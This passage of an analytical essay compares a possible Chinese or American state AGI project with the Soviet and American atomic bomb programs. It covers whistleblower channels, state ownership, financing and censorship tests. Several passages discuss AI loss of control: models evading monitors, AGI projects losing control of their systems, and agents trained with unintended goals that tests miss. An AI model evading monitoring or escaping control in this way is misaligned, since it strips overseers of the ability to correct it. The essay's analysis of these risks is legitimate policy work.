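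Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain the model if necessary and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this rule does not concern catastrophic risks. It therefore gives providers a well-used channel for reporting forbidden answers, but no channel for reporting a model that evades its monitors. A standards body published guidelines on AI emergencies in 2025, but they mention frontier risks only briefly (*AI Safety in China #23*). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports a state-led project to test models for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

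California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also forbids them from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Companies must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has passed similar protections and will require independent audits. These laws let bad news reach the government through employees as well as management, so an absence of reports is stronger evidence that nothing is wrong.

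American companies do not always treat critics well. Meta has enforced an agreement under which a former director faces a $50,000 fine each time she disparages the company. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotic feature, though the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. The index records no retaliation cases at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and its reviewers disagreed about whether this counted in the companies' favour. By the formula above, the lack of cases should count for little, because employees there have few ways to make a complaint public. The one Chinese case in the index, a woman Alibaba dismissed in 2021 after she accused her manager of sexual assault, became known because her post spread on social media.

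Western disclosure is also getting worse in some respects. The average score on an index of how much developers reveal about their models fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on Stanford's AI Index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models become too dangerous. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected that companies now make strict rules conditional on what their competitors do.

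By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the proposals required companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms others could verify, and that no company promised to go first. A researcher's warning could therefore convince the executives without stopping the work. In China, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, possibly as a precaution, according to Concordia AI.

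Public records may understate what Beijing hears, because companies can inform a ministry in secret. A private report is as useful for a ruler's decisions as a published one, but outsiders can't check it. A ruler whose subordinates all report in private therefore has little way of knowing which of them are leaving things out.

### A ruler with reason to listen

Rulers who fear losing power should be especially interested in news that an AI might escape control. A chief executive who ignores such a warning may lose a year's revenue or gain a year's lead, while a dictator risks losing power altogether. The Chinese Communist Party is unusually alert to anything it does not control, so it could take a warning about loss of control more seriously than one about harm to users.

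Chinese policy gives this argument some support. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers. On 14 September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee under the internet regulator, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), Xi and his state security minister, Chen Yixin, have also called for stronger control or security.

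However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the previous version of the guidance as non-binding, though a possible preview of future standards and regulations, and the new version makes promoting innovation the top priority. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. CAICT ranks the loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term. An official who reads that ranking has less reason to pass an ambiguous warning to superiors.

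A coercive state could act faster once its ruler was convinced. The Chinese government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, three days after it told the public that the coronavirus was spreading between people. Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, points to Beijing's willingness to slow model releases. In the United States, a company can pause on its own, but each fears that the others will carry on, and companies could go to court to challenge a government order to pause.

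The value of this speed depends on how often the ruler hears the news. Suppose a ruler learns of 30 percent of dangerous flaws and always orders a halt, while the leaders of an American company learn of 90 percent but halt for only one in three. Both would halt for 30 percent of the flaws. The coercive state could do much better if its ruler protected the people who brought bad news. But the ruler would also have to accept delays, and one who believed that a rival was about to reach AGI might fear that more than a dangerous model.

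China's record with other dangerous technologies is another reason to be cautious about simple predictions, because it suggests that a government that hides accidents can still prevent them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences that China has "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on the relevant measures. But aviation had advantages that AI lacks. Engineers understand why aircraft crash, foreign manufacturers and regulators share their methods, and a crashed airliner is hard to conceal. Even so, three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, killing 132 people, the authorities had not published the cause.

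### When rivals share safety technology

Foreign experts can also help a state find flaws that its own officials have not reported, but only if both governments allow it. In a 2024 article, Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* summarizes the article's main argument that scientists pass on tacit knowledge only if they trust each other, and that they build this trust by working closely together on technical problems.

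The argument depends on how complicated the technology is. In the early 1960s, the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to adopt coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple, so American officials could pass on most of what mattered by describing the idea, and they did some of this in public. Later locks were built deep into the weapon. A scientist who explained how to install one might give away secrets of American weapons, and the other side might have to reveal secrets about its own weapons.

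American and Russian weapons scientists managed this kind of exchange in the 1990s while working together to secure Russian nuclear material. They had met during arms control work in the last years of the Soviet Union and had some idea of what they could safely discuss. Chinese scientists asked for help with weapon locks in the same decade, but contacts between American and Chinese laboratories were newer, and the US government refused. Accusations of Chinese spying ended most of those contacts in 1999. Pakistan accepted American training and equipment after 2001 but did not let Americans near its warheads.

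Political relations explain only part of this pattern. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and worried about theft, but the Americans had also helped the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, when the technology was simple enough to share at a distance.

A laboratory can share some AI safety methods with a rival just by publishing them, such as a test for dangerous abilities, a list of warning signs or the idea of a system that halts every training run at once. Recognising that a model is hiding something, or that a test has stopped working, takes more experience, and researchers would probably have to look at each other's models and logs to teach it. China and the United States began an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Concordia AI. If Ding is right, their researchers should start meeting regularly well before either government has an emergency to report,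 and a state AGI project that forbids its staff to meet foreigners would lose this help.

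## State monopoly and private ownership

The American and Soviet governments owned their bomb programs outright, while private companies own nearly all frontier models. A coercive state that wanted an AGI project would have to build one from nothing or take control of existing companies. The United States has debated a milder version of this choice since 2024.

### Who owned the bomb

DuPont, an American chemical company, did not want to make plutonium. In the autumn of 1942 its directors doubted that the process would work, feared a catastrophic accident, and remembered that critics had called the company a war profiteer after the First World War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Groves won them over by appealing to patriotism and telling them that the president wanted the project to go ahead. DuPont charged its costs plus one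 dollar. It also offered the government all its patents from the work and promised to leave the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

DuPont hired more than 50,000 workers to build Hanford, and the government paid for everything and owned the plant. General Electric was running Hanford by the time DuPont agreed to build a hydrogen bomb plant on the same terms (Time's *How to Make a Buck*). The government could replace the operator and keep the plant. It had similar contracts with other companies and universities, including the University of California, which ran Los Alamos.

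After the war, Congress turned this arrangement into a legal monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up an Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough fissile material for a bomb. The commission also owned all fissile material in the country and compensated the previous owners. Companies could run the plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. The Act cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons or bomb material. Anyone who passed on atomic secrets to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. Even Britain lost access to American information, as Dennis notes. Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954 and let companies own reactors.

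The Soviet state had no private owners to persuade. On 20 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), Stalin's war cabinet, decreed that Beria's special committee would have authority over everything from uranium prospecting to the bomb itself. Beria's committee had ten days to list the institutes and factories it wanted to take over. It had its own account at the State Bank, and the planning agency had to include in the national budget whatever money, workers and materials the committee approved. No other organization could interfere in the work or even ask about it without special permission. The decree also removed Boris Vannikov as munitions minister so that he could run the new directorate.

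The American project was nearly as secret as the Soviet one during the war, and few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. But DuPont could have refused to take part, and Congress later debated the state monopoly and established it through a law that it could change.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Governments had to pay for the bomb because the state was its only possible customer, and DuPont was glad to give up the business. An AI company, however, can sell the same model to banks, hospitals and ministries in many countries, so investors compete to fund it.

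Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) gives further figures for investment and revenue.

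| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending on infrastructure, 2026 | up to $828 billion | $139 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Annual revenue from AI models | about $107 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $10.7 billion |
| An example of state spending | $13.4 billion requested for military autonomy, 2026 | about $60 billion a year planned for computing networks |

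The state figures are not directly comparable. Much of the American request was for drones. The Chinese figure comes from Goldman Sachs, which reports a plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Some of that money may also be counted in Rhodium Group's total, which includes three state-owned telecom companies. Even so, the Chinese state pays for a larger share of AI infrastructure in its country than the American government does.

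Taking over all this spending would be expensive for either government. The American total is close to the annual defence budget of about $1 trillion. It equals roughly 2.5 percent of national income, whereas the entire wartime bomb program cost 0.75 percent of a single year's income. The Chinese total is about half of the country's official defence budget for 2025. A state AGI project would cost less because it would not need data centres to serve the public.

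The money would help China's developers. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said. Revenue from the AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's infrastructure spending, and most of the rest has to come from shopping, advertising, loans and investors. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025 but ran 16 billion short in the first half of 2026. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group study, thinks finance will probably limit China more than chips will in the long run.

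### Subsidies and government contracts

A subsidy is the least intrusive way for a state to influence an AI company. In October 2026 DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion. State investors supplied 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in the previous round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Their share comes to about 28 billion yuan. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirm that the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom took part.

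State money can also be hard to see. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund to a district office. None of them appeared on the company's own shareholder list, because they had invested through funds and partnerships. But a stake does not necessarily give the state control, and in August 2026 the founders still controlled 81.6 percent of DeepSeek and 51.8 percent of Moonshot.

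Subsidies give the state a share of any profits and some influence over what companies build. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the terms of state funding now have a disproportionate effect on what companies build. The risk is that officials choose badly. Government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade, and Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* finds that they tended to back AI firms that had produced less software than the firms private investors chose. The state-backed firms grew faster afterwards, perhaps because the money helped, or just because small firms have more room to grow. So far, most of the state's money has gone elsewhere. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds the heaviest support in chipmaking, and Rhodium Group expects that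 to continue.

Buying the companies' products gives the state more say over what they make. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI civil servants" that used DeepSeek's model to process documents and residents' requests. But DeepSeek had published the weights, so a government office could run the model without paying the company. Contracts can help companies that charge for installation and support, but their engineers may then spend their time customizing models for local offices.

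A company that works for the state can lose access to foreign technology. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its trade blacklist and accused it of helping to modernize the Chinese military. The blacklist made American chips and software harder for Zhipu to buy legally, but the company still developed strong models.

### Party influence and directed chip purchases

Chinese law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up branches inside them. State funds have also bought 1 percent stakes in important subsidiaries of internet companies. ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary sold one in 2021, and the buyer got a seat on its board. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Liang and the heads of several technology companies to a meeting in Beijing, where he encouraged private business and reminded them of their duty to the country.

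This kind of influence costs the state almost nothing and leaves the companies to raise their own capital. Officials learn what the companies are planning and can object early. Together with the travel limits on leading researchers, though, it gives ambitious staff a reason to work abroad. It also makes some foreign customers wary. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, partly because they feared that Beijing could obtain users' data.

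Investors remember the party's crackdown on technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant from listing its shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them. The wider crackdown that followed reduced the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. Another crackdown would make it harder for AI companies that need tens of billions of yuan to raise the money from investors.

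Telling companies which chips to buy interferes directly with research. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Officials later ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. ByteDance increased its 2026 investment budget by at least 25 percent and gave domestic chips a larger share, partly to follow Beijing's wishes, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026).

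The order guarantees Huawei a market and gives the state some protection against an embargo, but the companies lose computing power. Suppose a company spends 100 billion yuan on chips, and domestic chips do half as much work per yuan as Nvidia's. If it has to spend 30 billion of that on domestic chips, it gets 15 percent less compute. Engineers also have to rewrite software, and a failed training run like DeepSeek's on Huawei chips can set a company back months. Companies that can't get Nvidia chips anyway lose much less from the order.

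### Merger and seizure

A coercive state could also merge its AI companies. Beijing has often combined state-owned firms, including the two largest trainmakers in 2015, but private companies are harder to combine. In May 2025 the chip designer Hygon and the server maker Sugon, both with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a merger that would have given China a stronger supplier of AI computers, but they called it off in December. Beijing can stop a deal, as it showed when it made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, but there is no public evidence that it has tried to merge the leading model developers.

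A merger would devote the best researchers and most of the chips to one training run, but it would reduce the number of independent attempts. If five laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of finding an important new method in a given year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. A merged laboratory could match this only if its director let five teams pursue different ideas. The director would be under pressure to choose one idea, as Khariton was when he slowed work on his own bomb design to copy the American design.

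Both nuclear powers eventually decided they needed a second weapons laboratory. The United States opened Livermore in 1952, and the Soviet Union opened one in the Urals in 1955. A state can therefore own the whole program and still have competition within it, but officials have to organize that competition and can also end it.

Seizure is the most intrusive option. The state would get the weights, training code, chips and staff at once, and could keep all later work secret. In 2018 China seized Anbang, a private insurer that had bought hotels around the world, and prosecuted its chairman. It has not publicly seized a leading AI developer.

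The state could bear the loss of AI revenue because there is so little of it. It would lose much more if investors stopped funding other technology companies or if a seizure damaged the businesses that pay for Alibaba's and Tencent's AI. Foreign customers would leave, and foreign suppliers might have to stop selling. Researchers could not easily emigrate, but they could work less hard, avoid the most secret tasks, as von Ardenne did, or move to ordinary software jobs. The state would also find it difficult to force them to share what they know about which experiments had failed.

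Beijing can get much of what it wants without taking these risks. It already has insight into the companies' plans, influence over their chips and a growing stake in DeepSeek. Seizing the companies would make more sense if China's leaders came to believe AGI was close and secrecy mattered more than revenue. Stalin began his crash program after Hiroshima, and a comparable shock could change Beijing's calculation just as quickly.

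### Idealist physics and obedient models

A coercive state may also want to control what its scientists believe. In August 1948, with Stalin's support, Lysenko and his followers defeated the Soviet geneticists, many of whom lost their jobs. Some philosophers and physicists then wanted similar action against relativity and quantum mechanics. They called these theories "idealist" because they seemed to make physical reality depend on an observer's mind, contrary to the party's materialist philosophy. A national conference was planned for March 1949, five months before the first Soviet bomb test.

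The conference never took place. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway recounts a story that Beria asked Kurchatov whether the two theories were idealist. Kurchatov replied that if the country rejected them, it would have to give up the bomb as well. Stalin then supposedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since "we can always shoot them later". The story comes from later recollections, and the organizers' months of arguing among themselves might be enough to explain the cancellation. But Kurchatov was right that the bomb depended on modern physics. No comparable weapon depended on genetics, so it lacked that protection.

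China tests AI models for political content before companies offer them to the public. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, including subversion and damage to the country's image. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a further set on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political.

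AI engineers can't use Kurchatov's argument against these tests. A bomb based on false physics would not explode, but a model that repeats the party's account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests can still write software. Political training may have side effects, however. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs and found serious security flaws in 19 percent of them. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike suspected that political training had caused this by accident, but it could not examine the training data, so other causes are possible.

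A state AGI project could avoid most of this problem, because China's rules on generative AI do not cover models that a developer does not offer to the public. The project could use an uncensored model for research and give everyone else a censored one. Officials might still hesitate to ask for a model that criticizes the leadership frankly, even though a ruler would gain most from such a model.

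Democratic governments also try to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Companies that did not want government business could ignore those standards, whereas a Chinese company that fails the content tests can't legally offer its model to the Chinese public.

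### Should the United States have a national project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its proposal was closer to an enormous procurement program than to Beria's committee. It recommended long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority for AI in defence supply chains. It did not specify who would own the resulting model, whereas in the original Manhattan Project it was always clear that the government would own the bomb.

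Supporters of a national project argue that a government could protect model weights better than companies do, stop American laboratories from racing each other, and apply the same safeguards everywhere. *Situational Awareness* predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development whether or not anyone recommends it, because no state will leave such a powerful technology to a start-up.

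Critics reply that many technologies with great military value, such as electricity, steel and computers, stayed mostly privately owned. Armed forces buy them on the market and keep only the final weapons secret. AGI may be similar if it is mainly a component of thousands of products. The comparison is weaker for the most capable models, because a thief who copies the weights gets nearly the whole product, which is not possible with an electricity industry. But Congress could impose strict security rules to prevent theft without taking ownership. Unlike in 1942, the government also does not need to supply the money.

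Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a national project with the present light regulation. They expect a national project to reduce misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but to make war and a lasting concentration of power more likely. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high either way. These ratings are only judgments, but the concern about power does not depend on their view of extinction. Whoever ran the only AGI project could use it against political opponents, and courts and Congress would have trouble supervising work they were not allowed to see.

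The American bomb program also shows the risk of racing against a rival that may not be competing. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since German physicists were among the best in the world. But Dennis writes that the Germans decided against their own Manhattan Project at about the time Roosevelt gave his initial approval in October 1941. Other historians date the decision to June 1942, when German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. Germany continued with small-scale reactor research, so Los Alamos, which opened in 1943, never had a serious German competitor.

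In November 1944, American intelligence officers found strong evidence in captured papers in Strasbourg that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British Mission, left Los Alamos soon afterwards because the reason for his work had gone. Almost everyone else stayed. The project had its own momentum by then, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose.

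The commission's case for an AGI race has a similar weakness. It offered little evidence that Beijing had a crash program, and the Chinese documents published since then still suggest interest in AGI rather than a race to build it. An announced American project could persuade Beijing to start a crash program. A secret Chinese project remains possible, so the sensible response is to spend heavily on finding out whether one exists, and to decide in advance what evidence would justify speeding up or slowing down.

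### What Washington can compel

The US government may prefer to buy stakes in AI laboratories. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes reported talks about such stakes in OpenAI and other laboratories. The government had already taken about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how far the government could pressure a company that resisted. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used mainly against foreign suppliers.

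The courts have given Anthropic only partial protection. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

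The government could therefore punish Anthropic for its refusal, but it did not take the weights or force the staff to build what it wanted. The company kept its other customers and in November raised about $81 billion by selling shares, according to the Associated Press. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might have given in. A Chinese developer in the same position could not, as its investors would know, appeal to an independent court.

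The appeals court accepted the argument that a supplier's ability to influence its own model is a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any company that keeps control of a model the armed forces use. The government avoided this problem at Hanford by owning the plant and hiring DuPont to run it. If officials decide that private control of military AI is unacceptable, they may want to own the models too.

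## Where the comparison with the bomb fails

A government that wanted to own AI models as the United States owned Hanford would be treating a model like the plutonium made there. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years of the bomb, while others study rivalry between nuclear powers, bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or safety rules for power stations. Most of their authors admit that AI is software with many uses, that private companies build it, and that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger.

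Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because few writers who use it want to transfer a nuclear policy unchanged. Some borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they turned mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rival could sabotage its AI infrastructure. The phrase can mislead, because nuclear deterrence worked partly because each side knew that the other had bombs, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to notice its rival's project in time. It could find a data centre without learning what the chips were doing. Stafford and colleagues adapted the nuclear concepts more carefully, by combining an arms race with a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature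 system sooner.

Other authors look for warnings in nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a country that was behind in AI could reject a treaty for the same reason. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. Many conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle because software changes quickly and is hard to inspect. That is true, but they could have concluded it from the facts about software, without the nuclear comparison.

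Hatz adds that bold nuclear proposals make bold AI proposals easier to discuss. This is true, but it doesn't show that the AI proposals are good. The call for an American Manhattan Project for AGI draws on the same history.

The choice of works also favours the comparison. Hatz left out works that discuss it without examining a nuclear case or recommending anything, so most of the sample comes from people who found it useful. Several lessons from the bomb do badly on a stricter test, which is whether the cause of the nuclear outcome also exists in AI.

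### One use against many

The Soviet Union could hide its bomb program in closed towns without losing customers, because the program had none. A state that sealed off an AGI project in the same way would give up the income and experience that come from serving customers.

The income matters less, at least in China, where AI laboratories still earn little. The experience gained from public use would be harder to replace. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks. If the public gives it 100 million tasks a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day, and some users will complain. If only 1,000 staff use it, for 100 tasks a day each, the failure happens on average once every ten days, and the staff may well miss it.

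A sealed project could get more experience by running thousands of AI agents on its own research, and American companies already learn a good deal from models they use only internally. But a laboratory's work is mostly coding and experiments, while AGI has to match people in nearly all intellectual work, including law, medicine and teaching. The project could lend its model to hospitals and ministries, though this would make it less secret. Or the state could let companies serve the public and require them to share what they learn, which would be closer to China's present arrangement than to Beria's. Either way, secrecy would hinder an AGI project more than one would expect from the bomb programs.

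### A known goal and an unknown route

After August 1945 the Soviet leaders knew that a bomb would work, and Kurchatov knew how the Americans had made one. Nobody has yet shown how to build AGI. Even people who have found the right method can badly underestimate its cost. The MAUD committee was right in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, but Ord finds that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times the committee's estimate of $20 million.

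Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when AGI was close enough for a Manhattan Project to succeed, a period they call the runway. It begins when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide the rest of the work among many teams. Before then, extra money buys little. Even if the United States had spent 40 percent of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Governments can also wrongly think they are on the runway. From 1983 to 1993, the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what we would now call AGI, with only a primitive idea of what it would take.

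In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI was approaching the runway but had not reached it. They allowed that it might already be there, if enlarging existing models was enough to reach AGI, or that there might be no runway at all, if AGI came from one sudden discovery. Much of their evidence was about money. They estimated that a project taking the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought private companies could not afford. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, and the computing for GPT-3, the most startling model of the time, had cost about $12 million.

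Five American companies now plan to invest up to ten times as much in 2026 as Levin and Maas thought only a state could afford. By their reasoning, this suggests that developers have found ways to turn money into better models. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons also suggests this. But much of the money pays for serving customers, and investors could be making DARPA's mistake on a larger scale.

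The other signs that Levin and Maas suggested are mixed. One is fast feedback. Researchers get it in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not in work such as running a company. Another is a formula that relates resources to results. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's error on text falls as compute grows, but not how much compute it would take to match people at nearly everything. Forecasters also don't expect AGI right away. In April and May 2026, before the strongest models of the autumn, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June.

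All this weakens the lesson that a coercive state can get a new technology by ordering a crash program. An order to copy a rival's working AGI would resemble Stalin's order of August 1945, but an order to build the first AGI might be more like ordering a bomb in 1932. Officials afraid to report a dead end could keep spending on the project for years.

Levin and Maas also warned that governments' incentives could change suddenly. Once a government believed that it could sprint to AGI, it would expect its rival to do the same, and might start before it was sure how to build it. They advised watching for abrupt nationalist turns in AI policy and for unexplained funding. China's travel restrictions on AI specialists and its draft export rules fit the description of a nationalist turn, though commercial rivalry could explain both.

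### A weapon that waits for orders

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea, which could then spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to inform his superior, Arthur Compton. Further calculations soon convinced the group that this could not happen. Ord finds this less reassuring, because secrecy prevented outside review and weapons scientists later made serious mistakes. In a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, they misjudged how one lithium isotope would behave, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted.

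Still, Teller's question was about physics, and a few people could answer it in advance. A finished bomb also did nothing until someone set it off, but an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. Training can give it goals that its developer did not intend, and no single test can rule them out.

A second AGI project could add to the danger, although the history of the bomb suggests that a decisive weapon gives its owner power and that a second owner restores the balance. After the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949, each government controlled its own bombs, but an AGI project could lose control of its system. If each project has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent with one project, 19 percent with two and 41 percent with five. The chances would not be independent if the projects had stolen the same model,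 because they would share its flaws and tend to fail together.

This argument is stronger the more likely a loss of control is. If Chinese policymakers are right that AI is governable, a state could control an AGI about as reliably as it controls a bomb, and much of what strategists learned about deterrence would still apply. If they are wrong, a state that caught up by theft would face the same danger as its rival and probably understand it less.

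### Scientists who can refuse

Beria could threaten physicists, but he needed the bomb and could not build it without them. If Kurchatov did save modern physics by telling Beria that the bomb depended on it, this is why the argument worked. AI that does AI research could make a ruler much less dependent on scientists.

Anthropic has published the most direct measurements. In September 2026, it used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites a securities filing.

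Other studies suggest that people remain the bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists. About 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck is moving to testing and checking. But checking may not limit all work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers who used AI to double their output of proposed code changes, and found no rise in the share that the firm later reversed.

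Automating a large share of the work can speed it up only a little. If AI does a fraction s of the work without using any human time, and people do the rest at the same speed as before, the work as a whole goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. For s = 0.26, that is 1.35 times as fast. For the work to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent of all of it, not just of the coding.

For a ruler, though, the number of people may matter more than the speed. Suppose each researcher has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing an order or warning an outsider. The chance that at least one person in a team of n does so is 1 − 0.98^n, which is over 99 percent for a team of 300, 45 percent for 30 and 10 percent for five. The remaining five would each be harder to replace and could bargain for more, but the secret police could watch them more closely.

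Scientists who quit did little to stop either bomb, and both programs carried on after Rotblat left Los Alamos and Kapitsa left the Soviet project. Scientists had more influence when they supplied information, as Flerov did by writing to Stalin and Oliphant did by flying to America. A ruler who replaced scientists with AI would lose some of that information and would have to trust a system that few people were left to examine. A state short of chips could run fewer AI agents, so it would depend on human researchers for longer. For now, people supervise the work and check the results, and they can still object.

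### Copying IBM

Computers resemble AI more closely than bombs do. Like AI, they have many uses, keep improving, and need both chips and software. The Soviet Union copied American computers as well as the American bomb, but had much less success with the computers.

According to Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, the first Soviet computer that stored its own programs was running in 1951, only two years after the first British one. But Soviet factories then produced many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners wanted a similar family and named it Ryad, Russian for "row".

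The planners chose IBM's design largely for its software. On 27 January 1967 a commission under A. A. Dorodnitsin recommended it so that Soviet machines could run existing programs, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Dorodnitsin later judged that Soviet software had been roughly level with America's in 1960. In 1969 Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer, proposed switching to a similar family of computers made in Britain and Germany, whose manufacturers were ready to help. Opponents replied that IBM had better software and that switching would waste the work already done. The government confirmed the IBM design that December, and Rameev left the project.

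The preference for IBM may go back further. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior Academy of Sciences official leaked a decision to imitate System/360 at least five years before the official date.

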